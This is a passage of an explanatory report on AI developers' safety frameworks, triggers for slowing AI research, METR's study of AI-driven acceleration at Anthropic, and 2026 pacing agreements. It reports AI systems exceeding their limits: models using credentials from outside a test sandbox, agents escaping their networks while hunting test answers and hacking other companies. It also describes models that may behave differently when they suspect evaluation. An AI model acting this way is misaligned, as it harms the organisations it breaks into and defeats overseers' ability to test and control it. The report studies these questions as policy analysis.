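The condition about overall risk is also easier to meet when the rival is more dangerous. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 4% chance of a severe attack each year, and OpenAI would add 0.4 percentage points by relaxing its own safeguards. OpenAI could argue that the increase isn't meaningful. If five companies reasoned this way, together they would raise the risk from 4% to about 6%.

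Whether the clause is reasonable depends on the kind of danger. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one unprotected model, so once a rival has released one, strict filters on OpenAI's models may achieve little. But when the danger is an AI system escaping its developer's control, a rival's uncontrolled model does not make OpenAI's safer, and a second uncontrolled model adds another chance of disaster. The clause still covers every category of risk in the framework, including AI self-improvement.

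Competitors can affect OpenAI's decisions even without the clause. When OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, they consider, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already create. They don't have to say publicly how much weight they gave that risk. The advisers then make a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who make the final decision.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critic found the 2025 version better organised than the previous one, but complained mainly that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work. That complaint applies even if OpenAI never uses the competitor clause.

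In May 2026, OpenAI still described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and published a separate document to cover its legal duties in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*; Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In September, Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

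### How the promises compare

| Promise or proposal | What triggers it | What the company does | What happens if a rival is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI | Stops competing and helps the rival | OpenAI may keep racing |
| Coordinated pausing, 2023 (proposal) | Any developer's model fails a danger test | All developers pause work on similar models | A dangerous model stops everyone |
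| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2025 | Its own model passes a threshold before safeguards are ready | Pauses training or release | Nothing changes |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | It has a clear lead, or every close rival is careful | Delays until its safety case or protections are strong enough | Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has a clear lead |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Its own model reaches High or Critical | Adds safeguards before release and, at Critical, during development | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, within limits |

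Under the coordinated pausing proposal, the discovery of a dangerous model is a reason for every developer to stop, whereas current frameworks can let a careless rival weaken everyone's precautions. OpenAI's clause, for example, treats another developer's release of a dangerous model without safeguards as a reason to relax OpenAI's own.

Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

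### Who checks whether companies comply

So far, much of the detailed evidence on compliance comes from the companies themselves. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found four shortfalls. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late and replaced some of the specified tests without updating the policy. Some evaluations omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Another set was not designed to show that the model was a safe distance below the danger threshold, because nobody knew how to measure that distance reliably.

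Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk. They are fairly small, and few companies would volunteer them. But the review could not test Anthropic's most important promise, to stop if it lacked the required safeguards, because that situation had not yet arisen. In two of the cases, Anthropic also loosened the requirement afterwards, by doubling the time between evaluations and dropping the fixed safety margin. It had sensible reasons, since rushing tests makes them worse, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is fixing an unworkable rule or escaping an inconvenient one.

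Since February 2026, Anthropic has relied more on public goals that it grades itself. One was to find ways around its own biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find flaws. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic reached this goal on 6 October 2026, before its deadline of 1 January 2027. This is progress, but Anthropic chose a goal it was already moderately confident of reaching. Anthropic's safety policy also calls for an outside review roughly once a year, which covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe.

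At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, also promised governments that they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. They made no exception for competition, which is hard to reconcile with a policy that lets a company accept a high overall risk because its rivals would create it anyway. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can change them and claim that it has kept its promise.

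### Honest clauses or empty promises

There is a good case that the newer clauses are more honest. If a company would not stop while its rivals continued, an unconditional promise to stop is misleading and may persuade legislators that they don't need to act. Anthropic now has to admit when it thinks its models pose a significant risk, which is more useful to a government than a promise would be. Promising to hold back if others do is also natural in an assurance game.

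A conditional promise works only if companies can tell when the condition is met. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information and will have to use its best judgement. If two careful companies both adopted its policy, each would have to wait only if it had strong evidence about the other. They might never get that evidence, and then both would keep going even though both were willing to stop. Anthropic's clauses are still better than OpenAI's in one respect, because a careful rival can oblige Anthropic to do more, while OpenAI's clause only allows OpenAI to do less.

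The timing of the changes supports the critics. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it replaced the policy that contained the threshold. OpenAI began its rewrite as Astra approached the Critical level. It had announced in 2025 that it expected to revise the framework before then, and it appears to have strengthened its safeguards, so a late change doesn't necessarily weaken a framework. But a company can't rely on a rival's rule if the rival may rewrite it just as it is about to apply.

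Companies could fix part of this problem on their own. Anthropic's board has to approve any change to its safety policy, but the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. If it had to give six months' notice before loosening a commitment, competitors and governments would have time to respond, and they could count on the commitment for at least that long.

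## Attempts to measure when a slowdown should begin

Companies can easily rewrite their thresholds partly because nobody has found anything reliable to measure. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set a point at which a model needs extra caution, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), but they share no benchmark. The main possible triggers each have a different weakness.

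| Trigger | What it measures | Who holds the data | When it gives warning | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations in a training run | The developer and its data-centre suppliers | Before training starts | Better algorithms get more from the same computation |
| Dangerous-capability tests | What a model can do in controlled tasks | The developer and any testers it lets in | Once a model is at least partly trained | The model may recognise the test, or the test may be too easy |
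| Automated research | How much AI speeds up the developer's own progress | The developer | While the speed-up is under way | The answer depends on the baseline and on guesses about the cause |
| Incidents | Harm or loss of control outside a test | The developer and the victims | After the event | A company that looks less carefully finds fewer |
| Inadequate safety case | Whether outsiders accept the developer's argument | The developer and its auditors | Usually just before release | Auditors may be under pressure to approve |

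### Training compute

Before a training run starts, its developer knows roughly how much computation it will need, and the companies that supply the chips and data centres can often check the figure. A computation threshold therefore gives earlier warning than other triggers for a slowdown, and leaves less room for argument about whether a developer has reached it.

But training compute is an increasingly poor guide to progress. When METR studied Anthropic in autumn 2026, the company's rate of progress had recently roughly doubled, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. An inspector who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed the acceleration.

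Inspectors could also count inference compute, the computation used to run finished models, since AI agents need it to write code and carry out experiments. But companies use the same chips to serve customers. Inspectors would need access to a company's internal records to tell the two uses apart, and compute would then lose much of the simplicity that makes it an attractive measure.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

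Capability tests measure danger more directly, because they check whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network. Their results can still be vague. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the best public models in early 2026 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 61 hours. If a rule had required developers to slow down at 24 hours, one company could have argued that it had passed the limit and another that it was only halfway there.

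The range was so wide partly because the tests had become too easy. According to Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems, which left too few harder ones to show the limit of its abilities. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% reduced its time horizon from 12 hours to about an hour and a half. When METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

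Even a good measurement can't serve as a trigger for a slowdown if nobody has said what result would set it off. In November 2026, Anthropic asked expert teams to work on biology problems with its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model remained below its higher biology threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know how much higher the estimate would have had to be to change it.

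### When models recognise a test

A test is informative only if a model behaves the same way outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated. Anthropic said this made the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. In its prospectus, the company called such awareness "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

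In one test, Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could not be completed without escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of cases, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The newest model may be much better behaved, or it may be better at noticing when it is in a test.

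If a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects half of its tests, a measured escape rate of 3.1% means that it escapes in 6.2% of the tests it doesn't suspect. If it suspected nine tests in ten, that rate would be 31%. Evaluators can count how often a model voices suspicion, but it may not voice every suspicion.

A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens tests of ability in a different way. A model that fails at a dangerous task may lack the ability or may have chosen not to use it, so a low score becomes a weaker reason to continue. A high score is still a good reason to slow down, because the model has shown it can do the task, whatever it believed about the situation. Anthropic therefore also monitors models during training, reads transcripts of their use inside the company, brings in outside testers and studies the models' inner workings.

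### How far AI speeds up AI research

How much AI automates its own development is probably the most relevant trigger for people who fear recursive self-improvement, and the hardest to measure. The obvious approach is to compare the same programmers with and without AI. METR ran such a trial but reported that developers' choices about which tasks to include had distorted the results (METR, 2026). One developer said that working without AI felt like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers leave out the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will probably understate the benefit.

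Asking people is easier but less reliable. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents said AI had increased the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times and its speed by 3 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects they were more cautious because they knew people had previously misjudged how much AI helped them.

The volume of code is an objective measure, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic, for example, reported an eightfold rise per engineer. In July, METR (2026) calculated how much faster coding would have to be to produce such a rise. If extra code is a poor substitute for other research work, coding must be at least 23 times faster, and researchers now spend only about a third as much time on it as before. If extra code is a very good substitute, researchers have almost doubled their coding time, and coding needs to be only 4.2 times faster.

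Anthropic also tests how well a model can substitute for its researchers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased system called Model 2. Mythos Preview would have exceeded a 52% threshold, had the company set one, but Mythos 5 would not.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR tried to avoid these problems by measuring the progress of a whole company. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating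 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic withheld information in a few cases because it considered the information too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index, which combines many test scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

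METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. People still ran the research and mostly used AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In informal polls, staff said that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into answering and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

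A rule that measured only released models would have missed part of the acceleration and triggered a warning months late. Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had finished training three of these between July and October.

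Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That fear is reasonable, but it gives companies a good reason to hide evidence that could justify a slowdown.

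METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It accepted that the public would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Even publishing everything might not settle the matter, because researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine the evidence.

A separate arrangement gives six METR employees roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings about risk, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. This would help with a slowdown trigger based on automated research, because METR could report that Anthropic had reached a threshold without revealing how. Comparing developers would require similar evaluators at the other companies.

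### Objections to the finding

Some critics doubt that AI caused the acceleration. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, reports in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the sceptics included Seb Krier of Google DeepMind and David Holtz of OpenAI. Sceptics complained that the redactions left the study without enough empirical rigour, or argued that Anthropic's progress seemed to come from its spending on compute, which was growing even faster.

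METR's answer to the argument about compute covers only training. Ball points out that every frontier developer has also greatly increased its inference compute since METR's baseline period. But AI agents run on inference compute, so some of this increase is how AI speeds up research, not an alternative explanation for the speed-up. The objection is stronger as a prediction that progress may slow down when money runs short, if faster progress requires ever more spending on chips.

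Ball accepts that AI is speeding up its own development. He calls this weak recursion and compares it to railways carrying the materials for more railways. He sees almost no evidence of strong recursion, which would be recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's strict sense, without human help. He suspects that human researchers usually specify the "well-specified tasks" in METR's finding. McCandlish likewise said METR had found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

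The reaction to the study made Ball and METR seem further apart on what is happening than they are. Ball opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because safety researchers also depend on it. A rule that took effect only at strong recursion would protect their work, but by then people would have largely lost control of the research.

Other critics expect the acceleration to fade. In September, Ramez Naam argued in a guest post for Noahpinion, economist Noah Smith's newsletter, that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process. He also thought that each improvement in AI would produce a smaller speed-up than the last, that further acceleration would need exponentially more compute and money, and that there was no sign of acceleration yet. METR's study is good evidence against the last point, at least at Anthropic, but doesn't settle the others.

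Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but found that each further gain requires more resources than the last. They estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a partial reply, arguing that limited compute and long training runs would slow progress, but that acceleration could continue because better algorithms make both experiments and training more efficient. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved very quickly because it could check its answers and practise thousands of times.

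The two sides disagree about whether each doubling of AI's ability speeds up research by more than it makes the next doubling harder. Suppose each doubling makes research 50% faster and the next doubling 30% harder. The next doubling then takes 1.3/1.5, or 87%, as long as the last one, and progress keeps accelerating. If the percentages are reversed, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. METR looked for bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months and found no significant ones, but its view changed several times during the study and it isn't confident in the result.

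The index covers tasks that a computer can grade, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. METR thinks it could equally have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen again recently. The answer can also depend on the choice of index. In a separate analysis of public models, the research group Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures but not on a fourth.

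Forecasts would not have given much warning either. In a survey described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, was 8%. Effective compute isn't the same as a test index, so METR's results don't prove these forecasts wrong. But Mowshowitz notes that even METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

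### Has Anthropic reached its own threshold?

A few days before METR published its study, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that no current model had met the definition, but the company was still evaluating the data. Anthropic also admitted that it had not always noticed significant accelerations promptly and might miss another.

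Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the study and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Days later, the company released Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model had not crossed it. Mowshowitz objected strongly because he thought no one could be confident of that after METR's report. He also noted that METR's estimate was for a newer system, Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. Judging one model at a time could let a company truthfully say that its released model is below the threshold even when a stronger one is already speeding up its research.

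The arithmetic also leaves room for disagreement about whether AI has met the threshold of doubling the speed of progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the rate from 1 to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, which is short of a doubling. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of METR's confidence interval and 2.44 at the top.

### One set of readings, two decisions

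In a hypothetical case, the same evaluator studies two equally advanced companies and gets METR's figures for both: progress at 1.9 times the old rate, an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and an AI share of 80%. Each company has promised to return to its old pace if research "accelerates dramatically", but they define that phrase differently.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | All acceleration | Only the part that AI caused |
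| Which estimate it uses | The best estimate | The bottom of the interval |
| Threshold | 1.75 times the old rate | 2 times the old rate |
| Result | 1.9 | 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 |
| Obligation | Must slow down | May continue |

Both definitions are defensible. Company A thinks safety work will fall behind whatever the cause of the acceleration, and does not want to wait for certainty. Company B wants to be confident that AI is causing the acceleration before giving up revenue. But B would not have to slow down until the bottom of its interval reached 2.25, since 1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2. If the interval kept the same proportions, B's best estimate would by then be about 2.85, or almost three years of progress in one.

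If company A slows to its old pace for six months while company B continues at 1.9 times that pace, B makes 11.4 months of progress to A's six. That 5.4-month gain is almost enough to close a six-month lead, so A would want to know B's rule before accepting its own. A shared evaluator would not solve this problem unless the companies also agreed on the baseline, the cause and how much certainty to require.

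### Incidents

Incidents are harder to explain away than test scores because they happen outside the laboratory. On 21 July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped their own networks while looking for the answers to a test, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such an incident can persuade people who distrust forecasts. As this case shows, the main problem with waiting for incidents is that the system has already escaped by the time anyone acts.

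The developer is often the first to know about an incident, and may have commercial reasons to describe it as minor. Counting incidents also penalises careful companies. One that records everything its agents do will find more misbehaviour than one that checks a small sample, even if their models are equally safe. Ball supports a duty to disclose worrying incidents that caused no material harm. This would provide more warning, but a duty to report is easier to accept if the report doesn't automatically stop the company's work.

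A clean record can also mislead. If a company runs an agent 10,000 times without a serious incident, the true incident rate could be as high as about three in 10,000, at a 95% confidence level. Over a million runs, that would mean around 300 incidents. This calculation also assumes that the next model will behave like the last one.

### Failure to make a safety case

With the triggers above, a developer may continue until somebody finds evidence of danger. A safety-case rule instead requires the developer to stop unless it can show that its system is safe enough. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a process in which a company, before deploying a model, would have to argue convincingly that the model would neither cause harm nor escape human control. If outside auditors were not convinced, the company would have to halt development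 until it had dealt with their concerns.

To achieve the AI Futures Project's illustrative fall in risk from 75% to about 40%, such a regime would have to cut Gan's accumulated hazard H from 1.39 to 0.51, or by almost two thirds. The group's example limit of 1% risk a month for each company would lead to a similar total. If three companies operated at that limit for 18 months, H would be 3 × 0.01 × 18 = 0.54, which corresponds to a 42% chance of catastrophe.

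A monthly limit doesn't cap the total risk, however. If the same three companies took 36 months and stayed at the limit throughout, the chance would rise to 66%. The regime would need to reduce the permitted risk over time, or limit how long companies could stay at the maximum. It would also need auditors who could tell a monthly risk of 1% from one of 3%, which nobody currently knows how to do.

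Westover's objections appeared on the AI Futures Project's own blog. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to make judgements with no principled basis, under great pressure to let development continue, so companies might carry on as before with the auditors' approval. He also thinks that checks before deployment come too late, and compares them to planning to brake only near the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects. Requiring a safety case before training or internal use would partly answer this objection, but before training the auditors would have to judge a model that did not yet exist.

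METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research in May 2026 and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR criticised for its small sample and its framing. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report depended substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests. Under a strict safety-case rule, Anthropic's failure to show that the risk was low would have been enough to stop development, even though METR did not show that the risk was high.

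### Rules that need no trigger

Some proposals avoid the need to measure when a slowdown should begin by starting one immediately. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants developers to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so he considers starting much more important than finding exactly the right moment.

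Regulators could also apply a compute ceiling without judging whether a particular model is dangerous. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would cover every training run from the day it took effect. But computation is only a loose measure of danger. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given capability each year, a run at the ceiling after three years would match the capability of a run eight times as large today. To hold capability steady, regulators would have to cut the ceiling to about 1.25 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP by then. A ceiling on training also wouldn't limit the use of existing models, which contributed some of the acceleration at Anthropic.

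To enforce a fixed waiting period, inspectors need only two dates and a reliable way to know when each model was finished. The wait would be the same for harmless and dangerous models, which makes it wasteful but hard to dispute. Adding exceptions brings back the measurement problem. For example, Amodei's proposed wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days would apply only before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, so companies could argue about what counts as "much stronger".

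Smith doubts that any of this would do enough. He argues that if AI is going to start improving itself explosively, halving the pace of development might delay that from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and only a complete halt would prevent it, which he doesn't believe is possible. Lifland agrees that a couple of years would be too short, which is why he wants to use the pause to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. To do that, the United States would have to know how quickly Chinese developers were progressing, which is even harder to measure than progress at Anthropic.

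## How AI companies tried to agree on a slower pace in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. OpenAI answered that governments would have to decide. Both positions allowed the companies to continue development until others acted.

By the end of July, AI companies had a stronger reason to act. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Other developers soon reported similar incidents, which made it harder to blame a single careless company. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these incidents by date. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs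 and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta's Muse hacked a company during a badly configured test, and Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

### A request for tools

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

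OpenAI supported the letter in a company statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces. The company said AI might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. OpenAI accepted a slowdown in principle, but it didn't say how much acceleration would justify one, and it wanted the government to act first.

On 4 September, state legislators called for a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework. A state has little power over developers elsewhere, so a framework covering all frontier developers would have to depend largely on the companies agreeing to it.

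### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* eight days later. He had changed his mind about slowing down for two reasons. AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

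His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law makes this difficult.
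3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to taking the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, much as some banks have supervisors working alongside their staff. He did not insist that the steps happen in order. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that laws can take time, so companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in parallel.

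The first step is the most concrete, but it doesn't slow anyone down. If evaluators report that a company is moving at full speed, the company has broken no commitment unless it had promised to go slower. The limits on speed come in the second and third steps, which depended on people other than Amodei and for which he gave no overall figure. This order still makes sense if companies won't accept a limit until they can check that their rivals are keeping it. But it also meant another leader could endorse the plan, and even carry out its first step, without agreeing to slow down.

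### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed

Altman went furthest, agreeing that the industry needed to pace frontier development. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea", said OpenAI would have them too, and welcomed a federal framework of safety standards. But he described the slowdown differently from Amodei, writing that progress should be slower than it could be because "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs", as quoted by the Los Angeles Times.

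As Altman describes pacing, a company slows down as a side effect of taking precautions, so it would slow down less if those precautions took fewer resources. For example, monitoring might take a fifth of a company's computing power this year and a twentieth next year. Amodei's second step would limit the rate of progress directly, and that limit would stay the same.

Musk first responded "Dario is right", which, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, did not commit him to any particular policy. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he then added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help against criminals who misuse public models, but it would not address Amodei's main worry,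 because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Alberto reports that Hassabis also expressed support for the proposal, but mentions a promise to admit evaluators only from Altman. Hassabis had said in January he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, so his view may have changed less than the others'.

The headlines about a consensus were accurate only in the most general sense. Amodei wanted a limit on speed, Altman expected safety work to slow companies down, and Musk doubted that research would slow at all.

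### Slowing down without permission

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, challenged the company leaders to slow down without waiting for anyone's permission. They could, at least in principle, since nobody was forcing them to train models as fast as possible. Altman partly agreed, saying OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He had already written in August that the whole field would have to coordinate, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

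But Sacks's challenge doesn't address the argument for a common rule, which is that a company that slows alone reduces only the danger from its own models and gives its rivals a chance to overtake it. In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. Companies that want to agree on limits also have to consider competition law, which is why Amodei asked for government support.

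Sandra Wachter, of the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Associated Press that the necessary cooperation between companies and countries was "highly unrealistic". She suggested that governments could instead make developers more liable for the risks they create, or restrict the electricity and water their data centres use, neither of which would require the companies to agree with one another.

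Trump rejected a slowdown. After meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in late September, he agreed that the two countries would share information about AI's dangers. But he then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China "by a lot" and meant to stay ahead, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. After an earlier refusal, Altman had joked in reply, "But you could win the Nobel Peace Prize, tho". He also wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

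Amodei and Trump both believe that the United States is ahead, but Trump wants to protect the lead by moving quickly, while Amodei thinks it leaves time for precautions, provided that export controls keep advanced chips out of China. Better evidence about the size of the lead wouldn't necessarily settle their disagreement, because a larger lead would strengthen both Amodei's case that America can slow down without falling behind and Trump's case that its present approach is working.

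### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name the administration now uses for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended without signing.

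The document is one page long and sets out four layers of controls and audits. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes each in full. In short, a company must

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and make sure that they don't break into other systems;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
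3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the whole system.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as their models improve. They accepted that it might later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The accord sets no speed limit or penalty and names no auditor. It also has no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its evaluator and the tests. The auditor checks whether the company's controls work "as intended", which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. A company could double its rate of progress and still comply, as long as its own controls worked as designed.

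These commitments are still useful. The five large American developers had already made voluntary safety promises at the Seoul summit in 2024, and the accord specifies who inside and outside each company should check its controls. An independent board committee could also make it harder for managers to ignore safety staff. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

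The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not name its members or explain what it would do.

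### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI stopped training some of its models twice in 2026, though news reports can make the number of pauses unclear. The first pause began in July, after the Hugging Face breach. Axios reported on 30 July that the breach had forced it. On 18 August OpenAI explained that it had halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had already resumed some of this work under tighter controls, so the August announcement almost certainly described the July pause rather than a new one.

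In August, OpenAI was also still holding back the largest reinforcement learning run it had ever planned, and much of its work on Astra remained suspended because the model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources towards safety.

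New incidents led to another pause in late September. Condon, writing for the Associated Press, calls it the second in three months.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
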